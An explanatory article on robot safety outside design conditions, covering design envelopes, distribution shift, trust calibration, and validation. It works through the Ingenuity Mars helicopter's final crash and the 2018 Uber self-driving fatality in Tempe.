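# Robots outside their design conditions: safety, trust and validation

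## What a robot is designed for, and what trust and validation mean

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically, with software choosing or carrying out the actions. Engineers build each robot for a limited range of conditions, such as particular floors or roads, temperatures, jobs and people nearby. A factory can mostly keep conditions within that range. Nobody can do that on a public road, a building site or the surface of Mars, so a robot there eventually meets something outside its range. Safety engineers, psychologists who study how people work with machines, and machine-learning researchers are all interested in what happens then. They use some of the same terms in slightly different ways, so the terms need careful definition.

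### The design envelope

A robot's design envelope is the full set of conditions in which its makers built it to work. These conditions include the robot's surroundings, its tasks and loads, the people nearby, and the state of its hardware.

Spot, a four-legged walking robot about 1.1 metres long, is a useful example because its maker publishes many of its limits. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Academia & Innovation Kit* (2023) lists slopes of up to 30 degrees, steps of up to 300 mm, temperatures from -20 to 45 °C, and more than 2 lux of light for the sensors that read the terrain. The optional arm can lift up to 11 kg, but only 5 kg continuously when extended half a metre. The company measured both loads at 22 °C. The sheet therefore has no figure for lifting 11 kg at 40 °C, even though that load and temperature are each within the listed limits.

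Other limits are rules about use rather than measurable quantities. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Arm Safety and Operations Manual* (2025) restricts the arm to professional use by trained operators in industrial, restricted or controlled places. It rules out homes and any job that involves physical interaction with people, although bystanders may pass through the area. The buyer must also carry out a risk assessment for the particular job before switching the arm on, so the manufacturer and the customer each set some of the limits.

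For automated vehicles, the written statement of the envelope is called the operational design domain (ODD). BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) quotes SAE International, an engineering standards body, which defines it as the operating conditions in which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". Standardland's *ODD* entry gives the example of a driverless vehicle that operates only within a defined area, only in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. An ODD can leave things out. These three restrictions, for example, do not establish whether the vehicle can cope with smoke, a street party or mud on a camera lens.

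### Four ways of leaving it

A robot's surroundings can change. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) imagine engineers training a delivery drone's vision software on daytime images and then flying the drone at night. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a learned system was trained on and the data it meets in use. Statisticians classify these shifts by which probability distribution changes. If *x* is the input (a camera image) and *y* is the right answer (whether it shows a pedestrian), then at night the mix of images, *p(x)*, changes, while the right answer for any given image, *p(y|x)*, stays the same. If a pedestrian detector is moved to a country with more people on the streets, *p(y)* changes instead, because pedestrians appear more often but look the same.

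The robot can change while its surroundings stay the same. Its parts can wear or break, or someone can attach a heavier load. In another of Sinha and colleagues' examples, a drone uses a learned model to predict how it will move in response to a given motor command. As the motors degrade, the same command produces a different movement, and the predictions can become dangerously wrong. The relation between *x* and *y* has itself changed, and a list of permitted weather and routes would not reveal that.

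People can behave in ways the designers did not plan for. For example, Boston Dynamics warns that if someone opens a door from the inside while the robot's arm is pushing on it, the resistance vanishes and the arm may briefly move faster than the speed its operator set, even though nothing has broken. European law has a category for such hazards. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), under which authorities approve fully automated vehicles, separates "functional safety", which concerns malfunctions, from "operational safety", which concerns hazards that arise without any fault in the system, such as fog, low sun, a missed detection, or foreseeable misuse by passengers or other road users. Most hazards at the edge of a robot's design conditions are operational, so checking for broken parts will not reveal them.

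The task can also be new, as when someone asks an arm that learned to wash dishes to hang up a coat. Sinha and colleagues expect household arms to face new tasks constantly, because the jobs in a home are so varied that engineers can only train the arms on a sample of them. In practice the four overlap, since a new task usually brings new objects and often a new room.

Staying inside the envelope does not guarantee success either. Sinha and colleagues point out that a learned model can fail on rare inputs even when the conditions of use match the training conditions exactly, because the finite training set contained too few examples of those inputs. The envelope that engineers write down in advance therefore differs from what the robot can actually do, which they discover by testing and sometimes by accident.

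### Noticed and unnoticed departures

Guidance from the University of York asks three things of an autonomous vehicle. It must operate safely within its defined conditions, it must detect when those conditions no longer hold, and it must then reach a safe state. The last of these is the fallback: what a robot does when it can no longer do its task safely, such as stopping, pulling over, kneeling or calling a person. For a road vehicle the state that the fallback should reach is the minimal risk condition, which the European Commission defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. (Stopping is not safe everywhere. Boston Dynamics warns that Spot may tip over if its motors lose power on stairs.)

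Every protection that designers prepare for a robot leaving its design conditions depends on the robot detecting that it has left them. Suppose heavy rain takes a self-driving car outside those conditions. The physical danger may at first be the same whether or not the car detects the rain. If its software registers the rain, the car can slow down, pull over or ask a remote operator for help, and the passengers arrive late. If nothing on board registers it, the car continues at its usual speed, no fallback begins, and nobody inside or outside is warned.

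Neural networks make it more likely than one might expect that a departure from design conditions will go unnoticed. A network that sorts images into categories typically turns its internal scores into percentages that add up to 100 across those categories. Unless the designers add a category for unfamiliar objects, the network still divides the full 100 percent among familiar labels, and one label may get nearly all of it. Sinha and colleagues note that such outputs are often "confidently wrong" on unfamiliar data. A high confidence score is therefore weak evidence of safety, though a low one is some evidence of trouble. Missing sensors can also let a departure go unnoticed. Spot avoids obstacles with its body and legs only, and its arm has no sensors for detecting its surroundings, so a raised arm can strike a shelf that the legs have steered around.

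### Trust, and a robot that succeeds 94.3% of the time

When a robot cannot detect that it has left the conditions it was designed for, the remaining protection is often a person who decides whether to depend on it. Much of the research on that decision starts from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See. The review opens with examples of people trusting automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers, which undermined their potential benefit.

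Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or a machine, "will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of leaving the job to the machine. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not determine it, since an operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it, or doubt it but be too busy to take over. What people do with a robot is therefore imperfect evidence of what they think of it, a problem that also affects the experiments on trust in robots discussed later.

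Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's capability, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, falls short of it. Lee and See also describe the specificity of trust, which matters a good deal for robots in the open. A person with high functional specificity trusts one function of the machine and doubts another. With high temporal specificity, trust rises and falls as the machine's capability changes from moment to moment, while with low temporal specificity it follows only the long-run average.

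An invented robot shows what the long-run average hides. Say it delivers parcels inside a large building. Within its envelope it succeeds 95% of the time; outside, 60%. It is outside on 2% of its deliveries. Its overall success rate is

0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.931 + 0.012 = 0.943,

or 94.3%. That is the figure its user sees, and the user may well form a fair opinion of the robot from it: good, not perfect, fails about once in eighteen tries.

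Changing the 60% success rate outside the envelope has little effect on the overall rate. If the robot always failed outside its envelope, the overall rate would be 93.1%. If it did as well outside as inside, the rate would be 95%. Over 100 deliveries, chance alone typically moves the observed rate by more than this 1.9-point difference (the standard error is about 2.3 points), so the user cannot tell these robots apart. If departures from the envelope are scattered at random, about 13% of users who watch 100 deliveries will not see any outside it.

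They usually aren't scattered at random. A burst pipe, for example, wets every corridor on the same afternoon. The failure rate then rises from 5% to 40%, but a user who has learned to expect 94.3% success still expects it. This user's trust is well calibrated to the robot's average performance but much too high for that afternoon. If the building changed permanently so that half of all deliveries fell outside the envelope, overall success would drop to 77.5% without any change in the robot.

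The manufacturer has a milder version of the same problem. Estimating the 60% with a standard error of five percentage points takes about 96 deliveries outside the envelope. Only 2% of deliveries fall outside it, so the manufacturer would need about 4,800 deliveries in total. It could test much faster by creating the conditions on purpose, but only for conditions that somebody has thought of.

Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust" and to show people how past performance depends on the situation. For the parcel robot, that would mean displaying two figures, 95% and 60%, with some indication of which one applies now. The indication is the hard part, because it requires detecting when the robot has left its design conditions, and an unnoticed departure is one that nobody has detected. Lee and See also distinguish three things trust can rest on: the machine's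 record (performance), how it works (process), and whether people are using it as its designers intended (purpose). The user who was given the 94.3% figure knows only the record. Knowing the purpose comes close to knowing the envelope, and a user who knew that wet floors lay outside it would have had a reason for doubt before the first failure.

### Verification, validation and the factory fence

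Before anyone relies on a robot, its makers have to verify and validate it, two steps that are easily confused. Verification means checking whether the robot meets its specification, while validation means checking whether a robot built to that specification is safe and fit for its real use. If the parcel robot's specification requires 95% success on dry floors, its makers can verify this with a thousand runs on dry floors. To validate the robot, they also have to check whether the buildings where it will be used have dry floors. A robot can pass every verification test and still fail validation because the specification omits something.

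*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper on robots for hazardous places, compares several ways of checking a robot. Formal methods, which prove properties of software mathematically, are very precise but may need a simplified model of the robot and its world. Physical tests are realistic but "will struggle to be exhaustive". Simulation falls between the two. The white paper recommends combining all of them and continuing to check while the robot works, because of the "reality gap" between what its designers assumed about the environment and the conditions it meets.

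A safety case brings the results together in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Regulators have recently made it central to their rules for driverless vehicles. A UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, says the draft required manufacturers to describe the ODD and argue that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk within its intended scope, but set no numerical performance threshold. A related UN regulation on approving such vehicles is still pending. In its notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the participating countries six months to object, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than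 a fifth of them do.

Industrial robots rarely needed such an elaborate argument about unknown conditions. An arm might, for example, weld the same seam on the same car door all day. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* explains that ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, treats the tool, the intended use, the task program and the workpiece together as one "robot application". With safeguards to protect people, the application becomes a "robot cell". The classic safeguard is a fence, though the standard allows others.

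Such a cell closes, or nearly closes, all four ways out of the envelope. The program fixes the task, the workpiece and the factory hall fix the surroundings, the fence keeps people away, and regular maintenance keeps the arm close to the state in which engineers tested it. Only a short list of situations remains, and a team can test most of them directly. If something unforeseen happens, the arm can stop where it is with nobody in reach. The ISO standard *Robotics* (2025) reflects this setting in its scope, which excludes household products and service robots in places open to the public.

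When a robot works without a fence, engineers can no longer list every situation it might meet. Sinha and colleagues write that engineers generally cannot identify every aspect of a robot's environment that affects its learned components, and they call provable safety guarantees "virtually unattainable" without restrictive assumptions. Even ten known conditions (light, rain, surface, crowding and so on) with five levels each make 9,765,625 combinations. Testing each combination once, at one test a minute around the clock, would take more than eighteen years and would still miss any condition the team had not identified.

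## The last flight of the Mars helicopter Ingenuity

Ingenuity was a helicopter weighing less than two kilograms that travelled to Mars with the Perseverance rover. In April 2021, it made the first powered, controlled flight on another planet. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built it as an experiment. For most of three years, its engineers deliberately flew it over ground it was not designed for, and they then investigated the crash that ended its flights.

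JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) summarises the investigation's findings. The plan was for up to five test flights in 30 days. Ingenuity made 72, covered more than 30 times the planned distance, and flew for the last time on 18 January 2024. JPL designed the navigation system for terrain it describes as "well-textured (pebbly) but flat". The team flew over uneven ground early and later changed the software to cope with it. The helicopter came down on its last flight because the ground lacked texture.

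### How the helicopter measured its own speed

A radio signal takes at least five minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so nobody could steer Ingenuity in flight. Engineers sent it a list of waypoints, and its onboard software flew the route. To follow the waypoints and land gently, the software had to keep estimating the helicopter's position, velocity and attitude (which way it was pointing and how far it was tilted).

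The estimate began with motion sensors, which measured acceleration and rotation. The software added up the accelerations to get velocity, and the velocities to get position. This method, called dead reckoning, also accumulates small errors. If the estimate of tilt is wrong by one degree, for example, the software counts a little of Mars's gravity as a sideways acceleration of about 0.06 m/s². After twelve seconds without correction, the velocity estimate is off by nearly 0.8 m/s.

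A camera pointing straight down supplied the corrections. It took 30 pictures a second for most of each flight, according to PetaPixel's *NASA's Mars Ingenuity Drone Almost Crashed Due to Camera Glitch* (2021). In an account that Gizmodo reprinted, Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first pilot, explained that the software read the time at which the camera took each picture and predicted where features from earlier pictures, such as rocks, should appear. It then found where they did appear and used the difference as the correction.

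Working out motion from successive pictures in this way is called visual odometry. In a simplified version, suppose a helicopter hovers level at height *h* and drifts sideways at speed *v*. A feature directly below shifts by a small angle *Δθ* from one picture to the next, and

*v* ≈ *h* × *Δθ* × (pictures per second).

At a height of 10 metres and 30 pictures a second, a shift of about half a degree per picture means a drift of 2.5 m/s. A single camera cannot measure the height *h* because it cannot observe the scale of a scene. A slow drift close to the ground and a fast one high above it can look identical, as *Towards Robust Monocular Visual Odometry for Flying Robots on Planetary Missions* (2021) explains. Ingenuity therefore also carried a laser altimeter. A Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for combining uncertain measurements, merged the altimeter readings, the motion sensor readings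 and the camera's corrections into one estimate, as *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed with the Real-time Mode-aware Dataflow* (2025) describes.

The navigation software needs features that it can find again in the next picture, and smooth sand offers few. Any such system picks out some bad features, Grip told reporters in January 2024 (The Space Review, *The ingenuity of technology demos*). The software looks for a consensus among the features and discards those that disagree with it. With only a handful of features, there may be no consensus, and "you end up tracking the wrong kinds of features". The software may then use a bad estimate to correct a fairly good one.

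The flight controller steers by the estimated velocity, so it cannot detect errors in that estimate. If the estimated sideways speed is off by 1 m/s, the controller will bring the estimate to zero while the helicopter is still moving sideways at 1 m/s.

### Flying beyond the plan

Ingenuity operated outside its original plan for most of its career. It flew through a Martian winter that drained its batteries at night. When a tilt sensor failed, engineers used other sensors in its place, and the helicopter kept flying. Its longest flight covered 704 metres. On Flight 61 it reached 24 metres above the ground, according to NASA's *Mars Report* (2024), compared with 3 to 5 metres in the original plan.

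Flight 6, in May 2021, nearly ended Ingenuity's flights for a reason unrelated to the terrain. The flight was meant to expand the flight envelope, according to NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*. After 54 seconds, a fault caused the software to assign the wrong time to every new picture. The software then mispredicted where features should appear and kept correcting for what Grip called "phantom errors". The helicopter swung back and forth, at times tilting more than 20 degrees, but landed within about five metres of its target, according to Space.com's *Mars helicopter Ingenuity experiences anomaly on 6th flight, but lands safely*.

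On Flight 9, that July, NASA deliberately broke the flat-ground condition by sending the helicopter across Séítah, a region of slopes and sand ripples. The designers had made the software treat all the ground in view as level to keep the calculation simple. If the helicopter is 10 metres up and the ground on its left rises by two metres, features on that side are only eight metres away and move across the picture 25% faster than those on the right. The software would register the difference as motion of the helicopter, such as a turn. NASA identified heading errors as the most significant result, since they send the helicopter in the wrong direction.

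Before the flight, NASA warned of a "distinct possibility" of a large sideways error by the end. According to Gizmodo, the team slowed the helicopter over the rougher parts, and it got across.

Before Flight 34, engineers sent Ingenuity new software that, according to NASA, let it identify the safest visible landing spot and divert to it, because rock-free airfields had been hard to find. The update also addressed the navigation system's assumption that the ground was flat, which had made the helicopter veer over hills. *Profiling Near-Surface Winds on Mars Using Attitude Data from Mars 2020 Ingenuity* (2024) lists digital elevation models (height maps of the terrain) among the sources for the helicopter's attitude estimate.

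A height map can repair a wrong assumption about slope because the camera is still measuring something, and the map helps the software interpret it. Over blank sand there is much less to interpret. The search for safe landing spots may even have pulled the wrong way, since a good place to land has no rocks and a good place to navigate has plenty. (Nobody has reported that this contributed to the crash.)

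### Flights 70, 71 and 72

By January 2024 Ingenuity had reached a part of Jezero Crater covered in steep, nearly featureless sand ripples. Chief engineer Travis Brown told a scientific meeting in December 2024 that the navigation system was "starting to struggle" on Flight 70, though it was still within the range the team had seen before (SpaceNews). On Flight 71, on 6 January, navigation problems triggered an emergency landing. The helicopter touched down moving sideways at about 2.5 m/s, five times the speed JPL had designed it for. It bounced and ploughed through the sand, apparently without damage.

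Flight 72 was a short vertical hop to find out where exactly it had come down. JPL's account gives these times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Before 19 seconds | Ingenuity climbs to 12 metres, hovers and takes pictures |
| 19 seconds | It begins to descend |
| About 20 seconds | The navigation system can no longer find enough features to track |
| By 32 seconds | It is on the ground and has stopped communicating |

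So the helicopter made almost its whole descent without a reliable measure of its sideways speed. Flight 71's landing speed implies a design limit of about 0.5 m/s, and the one-degree tilt error in the earlier example would produce a speed error larger than that in about eight seconds. The example only illustrates how small a tilt error would be enough. The actual speed error may have come from drift, tracking the wrong features, or both.

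In the sequence investigators consider most likely, Ingenuity hit the slope of a sand ripple while moving sideways, then pitched and rolled sharply. The sudden tilting bent its rotor blades, which were spinning at roughly 2,500 revolutions a minute, beyond their design limits. All four snapped at their weakest point, about a third of the way in from the tip. The damaged rotor then shook so violently that the rest of one blade tore off at the root. The vibrating rotor also drew too much power, which cut off communications. Perseverance later photographed part of a blade lying about 15 metres from the helicopter.

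JPL regained contact the next day, but the pictures that revealed the damage did not arrive until six days after the flight.

### What the investigators could not establish

Nobody could examine the wreck. The investigators had limited flight data, pictures from the helicopter (including some of its rotor's shadow) and photographs the rover took from a distance. Grip said several scenarios fit this evidence and that the published one is the most likely.

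The investigators are most confident about the start of the sequence. The flight data show that the helicopter ran out of surface features to track, and the marks in the sand show that it landed hard while moving sideways. Even so, Grip added that steep slopes may have contributed, along with the bland ground.

The order of events around touchdown is much less certain. In January, project manager Teddy Tzanetos said that contact was lost when the helicopter was about a metre above the ground, and that "we will never know" whether the blades broke before or after the power failed. The team dropped its first guess, that the blades had struck the sand, because all four had broken in the same place, which fits a shared bending load better than a collision. A structural analysis of the blades supported this. But Grip acknowledged that wear similar to metal fatigue over many flights, or unseen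 damage from Flight 71, might have made the blades break just before landing instead of just after.

Whether Flight 71 weakened the blades affects how much of the helicopter's loss can be blamed on the featureless sand. If it did, the terrain still began the sequence of failures, but did so one flight earlier, and an undamaged helicopter might have survived the second hard landing as it had apparently survived the first.

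### What the earlier flights had shown

Ingenuity's record gives good reason to think that its design envelope was much wider than its specification. JPL had specified a five-flight experiment without measuring the point at which the helicopter would fail, and it could not have discovered the real limits from Earth alone. Each flight that went higher, farther or into a colder season tested that particular condition. Flight 9 showed that the navigation could tolerate some uneven ground, at least with precautions.

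The opposite reading is that the successful flights gave no evidence about ground without texture. An engineer who thinks there is a 50% chance that the navigation would work over bare sand should still think so after fifty successful flights over pebbles, because those flights are just as likely to succeed whether or not the navigation would work over sand.

"No evidence" is slightly too strong, though, because landing on sand also requires working motors, batteries and blades. With invented numbers, suppose the engineer initially gives those parts a 50% chance of working on Mars, and the navigation a separate 50% chance of coping with sand. The chance of a safe landing on sand is then

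0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

After dozens of flights over pebbles, confidence in the parts might rise to 99%, and the result becomes

0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495.

The engineer is right to be nearly twice as confident as before. But no number of flights over pebbles can raise the figure above 50%, because none of them tests the second factor. (How much a long record can prove even under unchanged conditions is a separate statistical question, which arises again with driverless cars.)

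Terrain of the same type can also vary in texture. In 2021 Grip listed sand ripples among the features that the software typically recognised, and Flight 9 crossed some. A team that sorted terrain by type could reasonably have counted sand ripples as terrain the helicopter had already flown over, but the ripples at the final site evidently gave the camera far fewer features to track.

The second reading therefore seems more accurate about texture, and the first about most other conditions. The last two flights before the crash were the most informative because they took place over the ground in question, and both counted against flying there. Flight 70 was still within past experience, but most of that experience came from easier ground. The apparent lack of damage after Flight 71 could suggest that the landing gear was tougher than specified, or only that any damage was out of sight.

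None of this shows that flying again was a bad decision. Ingenuity could not leave the sand without flying, and Perseverance's main scientific work did not depend on it. Lori Glaze, who directed NASA's planetary science division, said the agency accepts "significantly higher risks" with such experiments. A short hop reduced the distance flown, but the danger was in the landing, when Ingenuity still had to measure its sideways speed.

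### What an alarm could have done

A simple runtime monitor for this failure would count the features the software is tracking and raise an alarm when the number falls too low. Ingenuity seems to have had some protection of this kind, since the vision trouble on Flight 71 led to an emergency landing. Although the detection worked, the helicopter still hit the ground at five times its design speed, because its fallback was to land and it could not land safely without the measurement it had lost.

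On Flight 72, a count would have triggered an alarm about a second into the descent, at a height of nearly 12 metres. Hovering would not have helped much, because the helicopter also needed to know its speed to hold still. Climbing might have brought more ground into view, but the published account does not show that there were better features nearby. An alarm could have helped more if the helicopter had a fallback that did not depend on the camera, such as a second way of measuring speed.

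Tracking the count from one flight to the next could also have helped. A steady fall might have persuaded the team to turn the helicopter back while there were still pebbles below it. By Flight 71 it was already in the sand.

A feature count would also miss some failures. On Flight 6, the camera images had plenty of features but the wrong timestamps. A monitor that measured how far features appeared from their predicted positions would have been more likely to catch that error. Over sand, however, a few wrongly matched features may happen to agree with one another and make a bad estimate look good. Using both checks would cover more cases than either alone. Monitors that learn to recognise failure from data, which researchers have tried on robot arms, face a similar problem in unfamiliar conditions.

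The investigation recommended navigation that can handle ground with few features, and more robust handling of flight data when something goes wrong. An essay in The Space Review predicts that the limit that grounded Ingenuity will be "relatively easy to overcome". That may be right, but some of the published work on later helicopters addresses uneven ground instead. *Structure-Invariant Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2024) removes the assumption of flat ground so that a future helicopter could fly among cliffs and craters, including in Valles Marineris, where the terrain can vary in height by up to 8,000 metres. More than two years before the crash, *Towards Robust Monocular Visual Odometry* tested then-recent systems on recordings from Mars-like desert in Morocco and found that a common way of matching features was not robust there.

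NASA is planning a new group of Mars helicopters called SkyFall. *NASA's SkyFall helicopters will 'show us parts of Mars we've never seen'* (David, 2026) reports that part of their appeal is access to places that may be impossible to reach by ground. Engineers will have had little chance to check the texture of the terrain in those places beforehand.

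## The 2018 Tempe crash and the person meant to watch the car

A self-driving car under test can carry a person ready to take the wheel, whereas nobody could take over from Ingenuity's software in flight. Uber was relying on such a person on the night of 18 March 2018, when one of its test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

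The car, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's sensors and driving software, was inside its written operational design domain. Uber allowed testing at up to 45 mph on mapped urban and rural roads, by day or night, in most weather short of heavy rain or snow. That night the road was dry, the street lights were on, and the car was doing just under 45 mph on a route that Uber's fleet had driven about 50,000 times. But Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk, which Uber had not designed the software to handle.

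### The last six seconds

The NTSB's data give the following sequence. Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | | | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | First detection |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
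| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering around her is no longer possible; a one-second delay begins |
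| About 1 | | | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | The delay ends, an alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | The operator turns the wheel |
| 0 | | | Impact at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software failed to work out where she was going. It predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and the usual goal of objects with the same label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally carry on along the lane. Whenever Herzberg's label changed, the software ignored her earlier positions. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the first prediction after a change was usually that she was standing still. If the label lasted a moment longer, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a car or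 a cyclist would. Neither prediction put her in the car's way until the last second and a half.

In Tempe the system kept changing the label on the same object. Discarding the history would have made some sense if each new label had meant the sensors had picked up a different object, because the old positions would then have been misleading.

The NTSB's measurements allow a rough estimate of what the history was worth. At first detection Herzberg was about 3 metres from the median (the strip between the two directions of traffic). At 3.9 seconds she was entering the left lane, about 6 metres from it. She had covered 3 metres in 1.7 seconds, or roughly 1.8 m/s. The car's own lane began about 4.1 metres further on, so at that pace she would reach it in 2.3 seconds, well before the car had passed. The car was then 74 metres away and moving at about 20 m/s. The steady deceleration needed to stop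 within a distance *d* from speed *v* is *v*²/2*d*, which here gives

20² / (2 × 74) ≈ 2.7 m/s²,

or fairly ordinary braking. By the time the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was only about 22 metres away at 19.3 m/s, and the same formula gives 8.4 m/s².

Uber's software could label people as pedestrians, but it assigned them the goal of crossing the road only if they were near a crosswalk. It might still have predicted a crossing from a person's movement if it kept labelling them a pedestrian, but it never gave Herzberg that label. Uber knew that people cross between crosswalks. It trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, and operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. This was a failure of validation, in the sense used earlier, because the specification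 omitted behaviour that the company's own staff saw at work.

### What the one-second delay was for

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second, a feature called action suppression. Uber told the NTSB it was worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake violently for a hazard that did not exist. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and look for another path, and the operator time to take over. The software did not alert the operator with a sound or light when the delay began.

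If the danger remained after one second, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. If it would not, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even if braking hard would have made the crash less severe.

The concern about false alarms was reasonable. Other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times in about eighteen months, although the NTSB does not link those collisions to needless braking. The one-second delay did less harm than the seconds the software lost to changing labels, and it has probably drawn more attention than its effect in this crash deserves. If the software had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking under the limits then in force. By a rough calculation, the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead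 of 39. Uber later raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up to 20 m/s³. With that limit and the same maximum braking, the car would have hit her at about 23 mph.

Uber simulated the crash using its software from September 2018, which kept the tracking history and allowed for people crossing the road anywhere. In the simulation, the software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her.

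The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, in 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, but a British research centre, Thatcham Research, recreated the scene on a track and found that a standard XC90 either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

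### The operator as part of the design

Volvo's braking was off and Uber's own braking was limited, so the last protection was the operator, Rafaela Vasquez. She was meant to watch the road and the software, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and step in without waiting for a warning. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. It concluded that such a driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

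Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Video from inside the car shows that while the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the crash happened one lap later. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the tablet that displayed information from the driving software, but the tablet's records show no such activity.

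When Vasquez began her training, each car carried a second person, who sat in the passenger seat and noted unusual events on a laptop. In autumn 2017 Uber moved that task to a tablet and removed the second person, which allowed it to run more cars. Other developers, including General Motors' Cruise, used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019). If two people each looked away 34% of the time, independently of each other, both would be looking away about 12% of the time (0.34 × 0.34). The benefit may have been smaller because the second person also had to attend to the laptop, although having a colleague in the car also makes it harder to watch television on the job.

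Cameras recorded every trip, so Uber could have checked what its operators were doing. Supervisors rarely watched the videos, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules, dismissed nine and retrained nine. Uber kept records only of checks that found a problem, so how common phone use was is unknown. Vasquez had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, but investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed her videos before the crash.

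### Why people stop watching

Automation complacency is the tendency of people supervising an automatic system to monitor it less well than they should. The NTSB cites studies of it among air traffic controllers, airline crews and people monitoring simulated industrial plants. The tendency is stronger when the system rarely fails, so making a system more reliable can lead people to monitor it less well.

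Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Suppose that a situation in which only the operator can prevent a serious crash comes up once in 50,000 laps, which is about how often the fleet had driven the route. An operator with 73 laps behind her then has a 99.9% chance of never having met one. Every glance at a phone has gone unpunished, and nothing she has experienced tells her that the next one will be different. Like the user of the parcel robot, she has learned the average performance. (Laboratory experiments on overtrust, such as the one with an evacuation robot described later, look at people with far less experience of the machine.)

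Some takeovers were more common. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and Vasquez took control three seconds later, so she could evidently respond to an alarm. But operators may learn to wait for an alarm if most of the failures they encounter come with one, and in this crash the alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact.

Companies can become complacent too. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, used the word "complacency" to describe Uber's decision to remove the second person when testing seemed to be going well.

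### Who was to blame

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was that Vasquez, distracted by her phone, failed to monitor the road and the driving software. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against their complacency, and it traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it named were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

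Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber, which quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to Streetsblog (2019). They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Newsday (2023) reported. Under the plea agreement, the conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completed probation, according to the broadcaster KTNV.

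Critics object to blaming the crash primarily on the operator. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, accepts the NTSB's account of how routine wears down vigilance, but finds it inexplicable that the agency then named the operator as the probable cause. Green also rejects "automation complacency" as an explanation because it places the fault in the operator's mind. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article, asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation.

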